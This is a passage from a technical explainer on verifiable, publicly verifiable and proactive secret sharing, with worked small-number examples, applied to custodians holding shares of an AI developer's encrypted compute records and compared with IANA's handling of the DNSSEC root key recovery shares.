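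An outsider can no longer work out the secret from the first commitment, 8. The secret could be 7, because 2^7 × 3^5 = 8. It could also be 1, because 2^1 × 3^3 = 8, or 0, because 3^10 = 8. The square-root search fails because every possible secret fits the commitment with exactly one value of b(0). The dealer chose b(0) at random, so all eleven secrets remain as likely as before.

Two custodians who pool their shares do no better. For any secret they guess, one value of b(0) matches the first commitment. Exactly one polynomial f passes through the guessed secret and their two shares, and exactly one polynomial u passes through that b(0) and their other two numbers. Pedersen shows that f and u also reproduce the remaining commitments. This is because, with h = g^d, the exponents in the commitments are the coefficients of f + d × u, and three points determine that combined polynomial. The two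 custodians therefore cannot use the board to rule out any guess.

This protection costs some certainty about the dealer. In the example h = 3 = 2^8, so d = 8. A dealer who knows this can give the auditor 9 and 4 instead of the correct 6 and 3. The correct pair gives 2^6 × 3^3 = 3 and the false pair gives 2^9 × 3^4 = 3, so the auditor accepts. With a real group, a dealer who cheats like this must have found d, since anyone who can open a commitment in two ways, as (s, b) and (s′, b′), can compute

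d = (s − s′) / (b′ − b) (mod q).

Opening the commitment 8 as both (7, 5) and (1, 3) gives 6/(−2) = −3, which is 8 modulo 11. The developer must therefore not take part in choosing h. Pedersen suggests that a trusted centre choose the bases, or that the participants draw them jointly at random. Another common method is to derive h by hashing a public phrase.

Feldman's commitments fix the secret absolutely but hide it only while discrete logarithms remain hard, and Pedersen's do the reverse. No scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can do both absolutely. If even an all-powerful dealer could not produce inconsistent shares, every number that passed custodian 3's check would lead to the same secret. Custodians 1 and 2 could then try numbers until one passed and combine it with their own shares to recover the secret. This would take enormous computing power, but the secrecy would not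 be absolute.

The choice of scheme depends on what the developer shares. Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues note in *Batched and Packed (Publicly) Verifiable Secret Sharing* that Feldman's scheme and their own variant of it require unpredictable secrets, while Pedersen's also covers predictable ones. The developer can therefore use Feldman's scheme for random segment keys but needs Pedersen's for totals, tallies and other guessable entries. Pedersen's scheme doubles the size of each share but doesn't lengthen the commitments.

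### Complaints

When a share fails the check, only its holder knows. Atapoor and colleagues give a typical set of rules for what happens next. Let t be the number of dishonest custodians the scheme should withstand, here two.

1. A custodian whose check fails posts a complaint.
2. If more than t custodians complain, the others disqualify the dealer, because at least one of the complaints must be honest.
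3. Otherwise the dealer posts the disputed shares, and everyone runs the check on them.
4. If the posted shares pass, the handover continues. If any of them fails, the dealer is out.

Suppose the auditor complains and the developer posts the number 6. Everyone can check that 2^6 = 18 matches the commitments. The auditor now has a valid share, but everyone else has seen it too.

Cryptographers usually regard this as harmless. *Verifiable Secret Sharing Simplified*, by Das, Xiang and colleagues, explains that honest custodians never complain about an honest dealer, so the dealer publishes only shares that dishonest custodians already held. But this assumes that honest custodians won't try to read the secret. Two rival governments might follow the protocol and still want to read the developer's files. Each published share reduces by one the number of custodians who must cooperate to recover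 the secret. Suppose the cloud provider and the auditor both complain falsely. Two complaints are too few to disqualify the dealer, but the board now shows their shares, 3 and 6, and the first regulator can add its own share, 7, and recover the secret alone.

A cautious developer would respond to any complaint by abandoning the handover, encrypting the segment under a new key and starting again. Sharing the old key again with a new polynomial would not be enough, because the custodians could combine their old shares with the published ones. But if the developer restarted after every complaint, one custodian could block the handover indefinitely by complaining each time.

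It may also be unclear who was at fault in the dispute. The developer may have sent the auditor 9 and posted the correct 6 only after the complaint, or it may have sent 6 from the start and the auditor lied. The board shows the same complaint and the same 6 in both cases. A dishonest developer could therefore send out bad shares at little risk, hoping that some custodian will fail to check, and correct the share whenever one complains.

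Signatures help with part of this. In Pedersen's protocol for jointly choosing a secret, the sender signs every share, and a custodian who receives a bad one publishes it with the signature. An auditor holding a signed 9 could prove that the developer sent it. If the developer sent nothing or an unsigned message, the auditor would have no proof.

Das and colleagues have custodians sign for valid shares instead of complaining about bad ones. The dealer sends each custodian the commitments and its share, and a custodian who finds the share valid signs the commitments and returns the signature. After a fixed time, the dealer posts the commitments, all the signatures, and the shares of any custodians who have not signed. Everyone can check that each custodian has either signed or had a valid share published, and that at least t + 1 have signed. A custodian of compute records who signed therefore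 cannot claim two years later that its share was bad from the start. But a missing signature does not show who is at fault, because the custodian may have withheld it or the dealer may never have sent the share. Publishing the missing shares also reduces the number of custodians who must collude to recover the secret, just as complaints do.

### Encrypted shares that anyone can check

In Feldman's and Pedersen's schemes, a custodian can check only its own share, so it doesn't know whether the other custodians, whose help it will need later, received valid ones. *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Stadler, 1996) addresses this weakness. In publicly verifiable secret sharing (PVSS), the dealer encrypts each share for its custodian, posts the encrypted shares, and proves that they are correct. Anyone can check the proof, including people who hold no share.

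The difficulty is to prove something about an encrypted number without decrypting it. Stadler's method for sharing discrete logarithms repeats a test that a cheating dealer passes half the time, so it needs many repetitions. Schoenmakers (1999), in *A Simple Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing Scheme*, needs only one short proof per custodian. The scheme uses a second base G, again a power of g with an unknown exponent. Custodian i picks a private number e(i) and registers the public key y(i) = G^e(i). The dealer posts Feldman's commitments and, for each custodian, the encrypted share

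Y(i) = y(i)^f(i).

Anyone can compute X(i) = g^f(i) from the commitments, since it is the right-hand side of Feldman's check. The dealer only has to prove that X(i) and Y(i) contain the same exponent, as follows:

1. The dealer draws a random number w and computes A = g^w and B = y(i)^w.
2. It hashes A, B, X(i) and Y(i) to get a challenge c.
3. It posts c and z = w − c × f(i) (mod q).
4. A verifier computes g^z × X(i)^c and y(i)^z × Y(i)^c. These should equal A and B, so hashing them with X(i) and Y(i) should give c again.

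In both products the exponent works out as z + c × f(i) = w. If the dealer had used two different exponents, both equations could hold for only one value of c, and the dealer cannot choose c because the hash determines it. (The actual scheme computes a single challenge for all the custodians at once, which saves space.)

Let G = 3, and let the first regulator's private number be 4, so that its public key is 3^4 = 12. Its share of 7 becomes 12^7 = 16, and everyone can compute X(2) = 13. If w = 6, then A = 18 and B = 9. If the hash gives c = 3, then z = 6 − 21 = −15, or 7 modulo 11. Without seeing the share, a verifier can check that 2^7 × 13^3 = 18, which matches A, and that 12^7 × 16^3 = 9, which matches B.

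To decrypt, the regulator raises 16 to the power 3, because 1/4 is 3 modulo 11, and gets 2. This is G^7, which has the share 7 as its exponent, and the regulator never learns the 7. Three custodians can combine such values into G^s, a random-looking number that the dealer has used to mask the key or record. Schoenmakers shows that the mask can protect even a secret as small as a single yes-or-no vote, so it could also protect a compute total. The public commitment g^s doesn't reveal the mask, under a standard assumption related to discrete logarithms.

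PVSS removes the complaint round. If a proof fails, everyone can see that the dealer is at fault. If it passes, a custodian cannot credibly claim that its share was bad, and nobody has to publish a share to settle the dispute. Custodians also don't have to be online. Chen and Lindell use this kind of encryption so that connected parties can check the shares of those who are offline. This would help an international body that logs in once a month.

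With five custodians and a threshold of three, the dealer posts eight group elements and six numbers per key, or about 450 bytes. For 113,000 keys that is 51 MB, which is still small. A more serious problem is that the encrypted shares stay on a public board indefinitely, so anyone can copy them and decrypt them if the encryption is later broken. Pedersen's absolute secrecy isn't possible here because it depends on private channels, whose contents outsiders cannot check.

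### A board with two faces

All these schemes assume that every custodian sees the same commitments. Feldman calls this assumption "very strong", and a dealer who can show different custodians different commitments defeats the check completely.

Suppose the developer controls the website that serves as the board. The developer shows the cloud provider and the two regulators the commitments 13, 8 and 16, and gives them their usual shares of 3, 7 and 8. It shows the auditor and the international body the commitments 4, 8 and 16, for the polynomial 2 + 3x + 4x², and gives them the matching shares, 1 and 7. The auditor computes 2¹ = 2 on the left and 4 × 8⁴ × 16¹⁶ = 2 on the right, and accepts. The other four shares also pass. Yet custodians 1, 2 and 3 would recover 7, while custodians 3, 4 and 5 would recover 8, which is neither polynomial's secret.

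The first regulator could later blame the auditor, even though the auditor is an honest custodian. When the auditor hands in its share of 1, the regulator will test it against the commitments the regulator saw, get 2 instead of the expected 18, and conclude that the auditor tampered with the share. PVSS has the same weakness, because a dealer can prepare a valid set of proofs for each version of the board.

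The simplest remedy is for the custodians to compare the commitments they received. In Chen and Lindell's version of Feldman's scheme, each party sends its copy to all the others and stops if any two copies differ. Comparing a hash of the whole board would be enough. If the dealer also has to sign the board, two different signed versions prove that it cheated. Five institutions that receive a batch of keys every few weeks could easily take a day to do this, but they must do it for every batch, over connections that the developer doesn't control.

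A dishonest custodian can still disrupt the comparison by reporting a false hash. To agree despite this, the custodians need a broadcast protocol, in which they exchange messages over several rounds until all the honest ones settle on the same version. Feldman describes one substitute for a broadcast channel that works if fewer than a third of the parties are dishonest, and another that works with up to half dishonest if the parties can sign messages. A blockchain can also serve as the board, and Das and colleagues point out that the custodians then need to communicate only with the dealer.

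### Slow custodians and missing shares

The schemes with complaints or receipts also assume a synchronous network, in which every message between honest parties arrives within a known time. The dealer can then treat anyone who misses the deadline as dishonest. In an asynchronous network, messages arrive eventually but with no time limit, so nobody can distinguish a slow party from a dishonest one.

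When message delays are bounded, a scheme can withstand t dishonest custodians out of n if they are fewer than half. The threshold k must be at least t + 1, or the dishonest custodians could read the secret by themselves. It must also be at most n − t, so that the honest custodians can recover the secret without them. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2t + 1, so five custodians can include two dishonest ones.

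When message delays have no fixed limit, the dishonest custodians must number fewer than a third of the total. *sAVSS* (Basu, Tomescu and colleagues, 2018) explains that with n custodians, up to t of them dishonest, a dealer can wait for at most n − t acknowledgements, because the dishonest custodians may never answer. But t of those acknowledgements may come from dishonest custodians, so only n − 2t honest custodians are certain to hold shares. Recovering the secret and helping the others rebuild their missing shares takes at least t + 1 honest custodians, so n must be at least 3t + 1. A group of five can therefore tolerate only one dishonest custodian, and tolerating two takes seven.

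Chen and Lindell tolerate more dishonest parties by giving up the guarantee that the handover finishes. Their scheme allows any number below the threshold, even if the threshold equals n, but any party can stop the handover.

| Setting | Dishonest custodians tolerated | With five custodians |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded delays, handover must finish | Fewer than half | 2 |
| No bound on delays | Fewer than a third | 1 |
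| Any custodian may stop the handover | Fewer than the threshold k | 2 if k = 3, 4 if k = 5 |

Stopping is tolerable if the parties can try again the next day, but dangerous if a custodian friendly to the developer does it repeatedly, because the developer holds the only usable copy of the records in the meantime.

Using a synchronous scheme on a network with unbounded delays can expose the secret. Das and colleagues show how this happens in their receipt scheme. With seven custodians, two of them dishonest, and a threshold of three, the dealer gets receipts from five and publishes the shares of the other two. Those two may be honest custodians with slow connections, while the dishonest two sent their receipts promptly. The dishonest pair then have their own two shares and the two published shares, one more than they need. Raising the threshold to 2t + 1, here five of seven, prevents this.

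An attacker could cause this deliberately. Suppose two of the five custodians, the cloud provider and the auditor, collude and knock the second regulator offline until the deadline passes. The developer follows the rules and publishes the regulator's share, 8, which gives the pair the third share they need. A two-week deadline would make the attack much harder than a two-second one, but a diplomatic crisis or a ransomware attack could silence a regulator for longer than two weeks. With PVSS, the silent regulator's share stays encrypted on the board until the regulator returns.

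## Checking and renewing shares while they are held

Standard VSS checks a share when the dealer hands it out and again when the custodians recover the secret. Years may pass between these checks. If the first regulator's disk fails, or an employee changes its share from 7 to 9, nobody notices until someone asks for the share.

Without regular checks, several shares may be lost before anyone notices. Suppose each of the five custodians has a 2% chance per year of losing its share, independently of the others. After ten years, there is a 4.6% chance that at least three shares are gone and the secret is unrecoverable. If the custodians test all the shares once a year and replace the missing ones, that chance falls to 0.08%.

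An honest custodian can test its own share by repeating Feldman's check against the commitments on the public board. The others would have to trust its report of the result, so they need a test that they can verify without seeing the share.

### Proving possession of a share

Claus Schnorr published a suitable proof in 1989. Anyone can compute custodian i's public value X = g^s(i) from Feldman's commitments. The custodian then proves that it knows the exponent:

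1. The custodian draws a random number w, called a nonce, and sends A = g^w.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
3. The custodian answers z = w + c × s(i) (mod q).
4. The verifier accepts if g^z = A × X^c (mod p).

The first regulator, custodian 2, has the share 7 and the public value 2^7 = 13. If its nonce is 4, its first message is 2^4 = 16. It answers the challenge 5 with 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. The verifier computes 2^6 = 18 on the left and 16 × 13^5 = 18 on the right, and accepts. If someone had changed the share to 9, the answer would be 4 + 5 × 9 = 49, or 5 modulo 11. The test would fail because the left-hand side would be 2^5 = 9 while the right-hand side would still be 18.

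The nonce hides the share, so the custodian must never use it twice. If the regulator reused the nonce 4 and received the challenge 3, it would answer 3. Anyone who saw both answers could compute (6 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 7, which is the share. A custodian that restores a computer from an old backup could repeat a nonce by accident.

The same calculation shows why the proof is convincing. Anyone who could answer two different challenges to the same first message could work out the share, so a cheat who doesn't know the share can prepare for only one challenge. For example, a cheat who expects the challenge 5 can pick the answer 6 and work backwards to the first message, 18/4 = 16. The guess is right one time in eleven here, and almost never with a 256-bit group.

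The challenge also has to be fresh. If a custodian generates its own challenges by hashing the first message, as the dealer does in PVSS, it could prepare ten years of monthly proofs on the first day and then delete the share. The hash should therefore include a value that nobody knew before the day of the test, such as random numbers from the other custodians.

For the 90-day log, each custodian has 113,000 key shares, but a single proof can cover them all. The custodian multiplies its first share by c, its second by c², and so on, and adds the results to w. The verifier combines the public values in the same way, which takes a few minutes at most. If the proof fails, the verifier can find a single bad share in about 17 rounds by testing half of the shares, then half of whichever half contains the bad share, and so on.

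Pedersen's scheme needs two nonces and two answers because each public value contains two hidden numbers. The test is easier with PVSS because the encrypted shares are already on the public board, so a custodian can lose only the private key that decrypts them. The first regulator would prove that it knows its private key, 4, which gives the public key 3^4 = 12. This one short proof covers every share encrypted to that public key.

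A correct answer to a challenge shows only that the custodian, or someone it could contact, knew the share that day. The custodian may still refuse to hand over the share when a recovery would embarrass an ally. It may have given copies to others, which would not change the answer. It may also have lost the share and forwarded the challenge to the developer, if the developer kept the polynomial it was supposed to destroy. The custodians would then pass every test, but recovering the developer's records would still depend on the developer. Requiring each custodian to answer in person, on a device with no network connection, would at least prevent this forwarding.

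### Auditing petabytes of ciphertext

In the layout with encrypted fragments and shared keys, each custodian also stores 2.6 PB of ciphertext, which Schnorr's proof doesn't cover. Asking for the hash of the whole fragment is useless, because a custodian could keep the 32-byte hash and delete the data. The verifier has to ask about parts of the fragment that the custodian can't predict. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese and colleagues, 2007) and *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) develop two versions of this idea.

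In the simplest check, the dealer splits each fragment into 4 KB blocks and posts the root of a Merkle tree of their hashes. The verifier picks random blocks, and the custodian returns them with the neighbouring hashes that connect them to the root. If the custodian has altered or lost 1% of the blocks, 459 random samples include at least one of them with 99% probability, whatever the size of the fragment. A 2.6 PB fragment has about 650 billion blocks, so each sample comes with 40 hashes, and the full response is about 2.4 MB.

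A scheme by Ateniese and colleagues makes the answer shorter. The owner of the data attaches a tag to each block, and the storage server combines the sampled blocks and their tags into one reply of constant size. But whoever creates the tags has a secret key that can also make valid tags for altered blocks. Here the developer would hold that key and might use it to help a friendly custodian. The Merkle tree involves no secret, which justifies its longer answer of 2.4 MB.

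Like trial recoveries, these audits are good at finding large losses, but a developer may need only a small loss to hide something. If a custodian alters one block in a million, an audit of 459 samples has a 0.05% chance of hitting an altered block, and even ten years of monthly audits would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. For a 99% chance in a single audit, the verifier would need about 4.6 million samples, or 25 GB of data. If the custodian altered just one of the 650 billion blocks, the verifier would have to check 99% of the fragment to have the same chance of finding it.

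Juels and Kaliski handle small losses with an error-correcting code, which adds extra blocks that the owner can use to recompute missing ones. If the code can repair the loss of up to 1% of the blocks, a custodian that wants to destroy even one entry must damage more than 1%, and sampling 459 blocks will probably detect that damage. Encoding a huge file in one piece is too slow, so the owner applies the code to small groups of blocks. The encoding must hide which blocks belong to the same group, or a custodian could destroy one group and leave the rest intact. Their proof is called a proof of retrievability because passing it implies that the verifier could recover the whole file.

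The developer does the encoding, so it could tell a custodian which blocks to destroy. The redundancy of the fragments offers better protection. Any three of the five restore the ciphertext, so a block that one custodian alters does no harm while three others still have the matching blocks. The hashes show which version is wrong. Three custodians would have to damage the same position in their fragments to destroy one entry quietly.

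Custodians who fear that can still run a full hash check. A fragment fills 130 disks of 20 TB, and a machine reading all of them at once, at 200 MB a second each, would finish in about 28 hours. The custodians could do this once a year, with another custodian's staff present to make sure the machine reads the real disks.

### Refreshing shares after a theft

Tests can detect missing shares but not copied ones. A thief who copies the cloud provider's share this year, the auditor's in three years and a regulator's in six will have enough to recover the secret, even though every share has passed every test. If each custodian has a 2% chance per year of having its share copied, the chance that at least three shares are copied within ten years is 4.6%, the same as for losses.

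*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) studied an attacker who moves from one computer to another in this way. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) applied the idea to Shamir's scheme. The custodians periodically replace all the shares with new ones for the same secret, so shares stolen in different periods can't be combined to recover it. The secret stays safe even if an attacker corrupts every party over its lifetime, as long as the attacker corrupts no more than t of them in any one period (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019, *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities*). With yearly refreshes, the thief needs three thefts in a single year, which reduces the 4.6% to 0.08%.

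To refresh the shares, the custodians add a random polynomial that is zero at x = 0. The secret is the value at zero, so it stays the same while the rest of the curve changes. Adding 2x + 5x² to the earlier example gives:

| Custodian | Old share | 2x + 5x² (mod 11) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cloud provider | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 2, first regulator | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 3, second regulator | 8 | 7 | 4 |
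| 4, auditor | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5, international body | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can still recover the secret with the weights they used before: 3 × 10 − 3 × 9 + 1 × 4 = 7. A thief who combines the cloud provider's old 3 with the regulators' new 9 and 4 gets 8. (The auditor's share stays the same by chance, which is common with only eleven numbers and practically impossible with 256-bit ones.)

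The custodians can check the refresh as they checked the original shares. The commitments to 0, 2 and 5 are 2^0 = 1, 2^2 = 4 and 2^5 = 9. The first commitment must be 1, because otherwise the refresh would change the secret. For example, a dishonest custodian who submitted a polynomial starting with 4 would turn 7 into 0. Multiplying the old commitments 13, 8 and 16 by 1, 4 and 9 gives the new ones, 13, 9 and 6. The first regulator's next possession test uses its new public value, 2^9 = 6.

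No single custodian should choose the polynomial, because that custodian could then convert stolen old shares into new ones. In the 1995 scheme, each custodian sends the others shares of its own random polynomial, and everyone adds up what they receive, without the developer taking part. For five custodians and 113,000 keys, the messages and commitments total a little over 100 MB per refresh. The segment keys don't change, so nobody has to re-encrypt the petabytes of data.

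A refresh that stops halfway can destroy the secret. If the cloud provider and the first regulator have switched to 10 and 9 but the second regulator still has its old 8, combining the three shares gives 0 instead of the secret. If the first two have already erased their old shares and one of the remaining custodians has lost its share, no three matching shares exist. Custodians should therefore keep their old shares until the others have proved on the board that they hold the new ones. But a dishonest or disconnected custodian can then prolong the time both sets exist. Yurek, Xiang and colleagues write in *Long Live The Honey Badger* that existing protocols for changing groups don't handle faults gracefully, so they designed one for networks with no limit on delays.

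### Replacing a custodian

If the auditor loses its share, the others can rebuild it without revealing theirs. Basu and colleagues describe the method, which uses a random polynomial that is zero at the position of the missing share instead of at x = 0. For custodian 4, the helpers could use (x − 4)(x + 2), which gives 2, 3 and 6 at positions 1, 2 and 3. They add these numbers to their refreshed shares of 10, 9 and 4, and send the auditor 1, 1 and 10. The interpolation weights for position 4 are 1, −3 and 3, so the auditor computes

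1 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 28,

which is 6 modulo 11, its own share. The added numbers hide the helpers' shares, and the commitments let the auditor check each message. The helpers would normally generate the polynomial jointly. Basu and colleagues have the dealer prepare such polynomials at the handover, because agreeing on one later is expensive when some parties are dishonest.

A new auditing firm could receive its predecessor's share in the same way, but the old firm might keep a copy. The remaining custodians should therefore refresh all the shares and give the old firm nothing.

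When the size of the group changes, the threshold usually has to change with it. Imagine that the auditor and the international body both withdraw. Recovery would then need all three remaining custodians, any of which could block it, so they may prefer a threshold of two. Each of them splits its own share among the three with a straight line instead of a parabola:

- custodian 1 uses 10 + x
- custodian 2 uses 9 + 4x
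- custodian 3 uses 4 + 6x.

Each custodian combines the three numbers it receives with the weights 3, −3 and 1. The new shares are 4, 1 and 9, which lie on the line 7 + 8x, and any two of them determine the secret. Custodians 1 and 2, for example, could recover it by computing 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. No one sees the 7 during the procedure itself. The same procedure can raise the threshold or transfer the secret to an entirely new group.

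During the handover, a thief might have two shares from the old group and two from the new, so *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) raises the threshold until the handover ends. It uses a polynomial in two variables, x and y, with a higher degree in one than in the other, and the parties change the threshold by switching between the variables. The protocol was designed for blockchains, whose membership changes. If nobody fails, the number of values the group posts publicly grows in proportion to its size and the private traffic grows with the square of its size, but both are tiny for five institutions.

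Oasis, a blockchain project, has proposed adding CHURP to its key managers, the protected computers that supply its encryption keys. In the design Oasis describes, compromising a single key manager would reveal past secrets. Adding CHURP would leave each manager with only a share.

### Erasing old shares

Refreshing and replacement work only if holders delete their old shares. In the last example, the auditor and the international body still have their shares, 6 and 4, after they leave. If the cloud provider also keeps its old share, 10, those three shares can still be used to recover 7, regardless of the new threshold.

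Share renewal relies on what cryptographers call the erasure assumption, which is that each custodian deletes its old share after receiving a new one. No custodian can prove that it has done this. It can prove that it has a share by answering questions that require the share, but no answer can show that it has kept no copy.

Not every custodian has to erase its old share, however, because two of the five can keep theirs without endangering the secret. Three custodians who deliberately kept and pooled their old shares could recover it, but they could have done that before the refresh anyway. The main danger is that an honest custodian believes it has erased a share when a copy remains. Backup tapes and disk snapshots keep old files, and a regulator may have a legal duty to preserve official records. A thief who finds such copies from three custodians can recover the secret.

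Custodians can make old shares easier to erase by keeping their shares encrypted under a key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs cryptographic operations without releasing its keys. A custodian can then erase all 113,000 old shares by destroying one key. But the other custodians must trust the device's maker and the staff who operate it, and the erasure works only if nobody exported the shares beforehand.

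PVSS makes old shares harder to erase, because a custodian cannot delete the encrypted copies from the public board, and anyone who steals an old private key can decrypt them. Custodians would therefore have to replace their private keys at every refresh and erase the old ones.

### The holders of the internet's root key

Since 2010, seven people have held shares of a key that decrypts backups of the domain name system's root key. The internet uses this system to translate names into network addresses, and the system's digital signatures lead back to that single root key. IANA, part of the nonprofit organisation ICANN, operates the root key and keeps the encrypted backups. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires it to split the decryption key into seven shares, any five of which are enough to reconstruct it. The holders must come from separate organisations and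 have no affiliation with ICANN.

Each share is on a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag, typically in a bank's safe deposit box. Under the policy, IANA takes an inventory every year, and each holder must prove possession. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, a holder typically sends a picture of the share together with a secret phrase that IANA provides. Like Schnorr's challenge, the phrase shows that the answer is recent. But a photograph doesn't show that the card's chip still works, whereas Schnorr's proof fails if even one bit of the share has changed.

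Kim Davies, who heads IANA, acknowledged this gap at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). Staff regularly used the smartcards that activate the root key in its quarterly signing ceremonies, but they had not seen the recovery cards since 2010. Davies noted that smartcards don't last forever and suggested retesting them every five to ten years. (Davies also said that recovery takes four shares, but the policy says five.)

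The workshop followed the loss of a share whose holder, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. Kaminsky had confirmed every year that the share was safe but kept its location secret, as the role required, so neither ICANN nor his family knew where it was. ICANN also had no emergency contact for him. Finding the right bank branch and getting access took months. His family eventually flew to New York, where the bank drilled open his safe deposit box and the card holding the share was still in its sealed bag from 2010. Recovery was possible throughout because six other shares remained, but issuing a new set would have required all the holders to travel during the pandemic.

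IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) includes rules, added in September 2021, for passing a key share to a new holder. Each holder should name an emergency contact. If the sealed bag containing the share is returned with no sign of tampering, IANA may give it to a new holder, but if the evidence is insufficient, IANA should treat the share as compromised. A holder who resigns hands over the bag in front of witnesses. The share stays the same, so IANA relies on the seal as evidence that the previous holder kept no copy. This is a practical substitute for proof that the holder erased the share, but it works only if nobody needs to use the share, and a custodian that answers monthly challenges has to open the bag to do so.

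Where the policy does require erasure, it treats erasure as a physical task. Staff who use temporary shares to move a new key between sites must keep the shares under an unbroken chain of custody until they destroy them. The new key may enter service only after that.

IANA scheduled new recovery credentials for all the holders, and replacements for two of them, at *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024), nearly fourteen years after the original ceremony. Three of the seven current holders have served since 2010, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. No contract binds them to perform their duties.

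IANA can leave such long intervals between checks because it can replace the root key. Under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if the working copies fail and the recovery holders are unavailable, staff generate and publish a temporary key. A new key cannot decrypt an old log, so custodians of compute records would need to test their shares more often and use a more reliable test than a photograph.

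Davies also questioned whether the recovery shares were useful at all. The shares unlock backups kept in the same buildings as the devices they back up, so few disasters would destroy every device and spare a backup. A sealed store of ciphertext in the developer's own data centre would have the same weakness.

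## Recovering the secret and identifying a false share

When the custodians need an old record, those who take part submit their shares and combine them. Plain Shamir sharing doesn't reveal a false share. If custodian 2, the first regulator, submits 9 instead of 7, custodians 1, 2 and 3 compute

3 × 3 − 3 × 9 + 1 × 8 = −10,

which is 1 modulo 11, and nothing warns them that the secret was 7.

### Changing a secret without knowing it

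*How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) showed that a single cheater can shift the recovered secret by an amount of its choice. The regulator's share has a weight of −3, so adding d to the share changes the result by −3d. To lower the result by 1, the regulator adds 4, because −3 × 4 = −12, which is −1 modulo 11. Its share becomes 7 + 4 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11, and the group recovers 3 × 3 − 3 × 0 + 8 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The regulator didn't know the secret when it cheated, but it can now add 1 to the result and learn that the secret is 7, while the others believe it is 6.

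If the secret is a compute total, a custodian could use this to forge a believable figure. A cluster of 100,000 chips running for 90 days uses 216 million GPU-hours. Suppose the limit is 100 million and the dealer shared the total directly. To protect the developer, the first regulator adds 40 million to its share. This lowers the result by 120 million, so the group recovers 96 million. Rejecting implausibly large totals would not help, since 96 million is plausible.

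The regulator needs only a rough idea of the true total. If the total were below 120 million, the subtraction would wrap around to a number more than 70 digits long (with a 256-bit prime), and the group would notice. The regulator also has to know who else is taking part, because its weight depends on them. With custodians 3 and 5, its weight is 5, so the same change would raise the total by 200 million.

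Decryption with a shifted key usually fails, and the group then knows that something went wrong but not which of the three caused it. The regulator can undo its own shift and, if it has the ciphertext, read the record alone. A dishonest developer could make the attack worse by preparing a ciphertext that opens under two keys and telling the regulator the difference between the two shared secrets. The regulator could then shift the group from the real key to the other one, and the decryption would pass the cipher's own test unless the cipher is key-committing. Even if it passed, the commitment to the plaintext on the public board would expose the switch.

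Tompa and Woll's remedy gives each custodian a random, secret position on the curve instead of one of the numbers 1 to 5. A cheater who doesn't know the others' positions cannot work out its own weight, so a false share almost always produces a value outside the permitted range. A 61-bit prime is enough to keep the chance of undetected cheating to one in a billion for totals below a billion. But Brickell and Stinson (1990) point out in *The Detection of Cheaters in Threshold Schemes* that the method doesn't reveal who cheated. It also assumes an honest dealer.

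### Checking submitted shares against the commitments

With VSS, everyone can repeat the handover check on every share the custodians submit. The first regulator's 9 gives 2^9 = 6, but the commitments give 13, so the others discard that share and ask the auditor or the international body for its share. Each share is checked separately, so if two of the five are false, the other three are still enough to recover the secret.

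In PVSS, the custodian submits a decrypted value and proves that it decrypted correctly. The first regulator's public key was 3^4 = 12, and it decrypted its encrypted share, 16, to 2. It proved that the same private exponent turns 3 into 12 and 2 into 16, without revealing that the exponent is 4.

Hashes are a simpler alternative if the dealer is honest. Cafaro and Pellè (2014), in *Space-efficient Verifiable Secret Sharing Using Polynomial Interpolation*, describe publishing either a hash of the secret, which shows that someone cheated, or a hash of each share, which identifies the cheater. Plain hashes are unsafe if the secret is a guessable total. Two colluding custodians could guess the total, compute the third share that it implies, and compare its hash with the published one. Hashes of the shares also don't show that the shares are consistent with one another, so a dishonest dealer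 could still cause different groups of custodians to recover different secrets.

### Using spare shares to correct errors

When more than three custodians submit shares, the extra shares provide another check. McEliece and Sarwate observed in *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* (1981) that Shamir's shares are closely related to a standard error-correcting code. Brickell and Stinson explain that, as a result, any k + 2e shares are enough to recover a secret with a threshold of k if at most e of them are false. With a threshold of three, correcting one false share therefore takes five shares, and correcting two takes seven.

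Suppose the five shares are 3, 9, 8, 6 and 1, and only the first regulator's share, 9, is false. Of the ten possible groups of three shares, the four without the 9 all give 7 as the secret, while the six with it give 1, 3, 0, 8, 6 and 10. The custodians can conclude that the secret is 7 and that the first regulator's share is wrong.

Two colluding custodians can make this method blame an honest one. The cloud provider and the auditor each add 2 to their shares and submit 5 and 8. The five shares are now 5, 7, 8, 8 and 1, and the first four lie on the parabola 2 + 9x + 5x². A group that corrects single errors would recover the wrong secret, 2, and blame the international body, whose share is genuine. The cheaters don't need to know anyone else's share, only to add the values of a polynomial that is zero at the two regulators' positions, here (x − 2)(x − 3).

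To prevent this, the group can require all five shares to agree. Two false shares cannot pass that test, because the three honest ones fix the parabola. But then even one false share blocks the recovery, so the group must choose between detecting two false shares and correcting one. A better calculation would not help because, as Cevallos, Fehr and colleagues explain in *Unconditionally-Secure Robust Secret Sharing with Compact Shares*, any three of the five shares lie on some parabola and could be the honest ones. Commitments show which shares are false. The false 5 and 8 give 2^5 = 9 and 2^8 = 3 instead of the 8 and 18 required by the board.

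### Authentication tags

Rabin and Ben-Or (1989), in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority*, let the custodians check one another's shares without relying on any unproven mathematical assumption. For each share s and each custodian who may later have to check it, the dealer draws a random y and a random b other than zero, and computes

c = s + b × y (mod q).

The holder of the share gets y, which serves as its tag, and the checker gets b and c.

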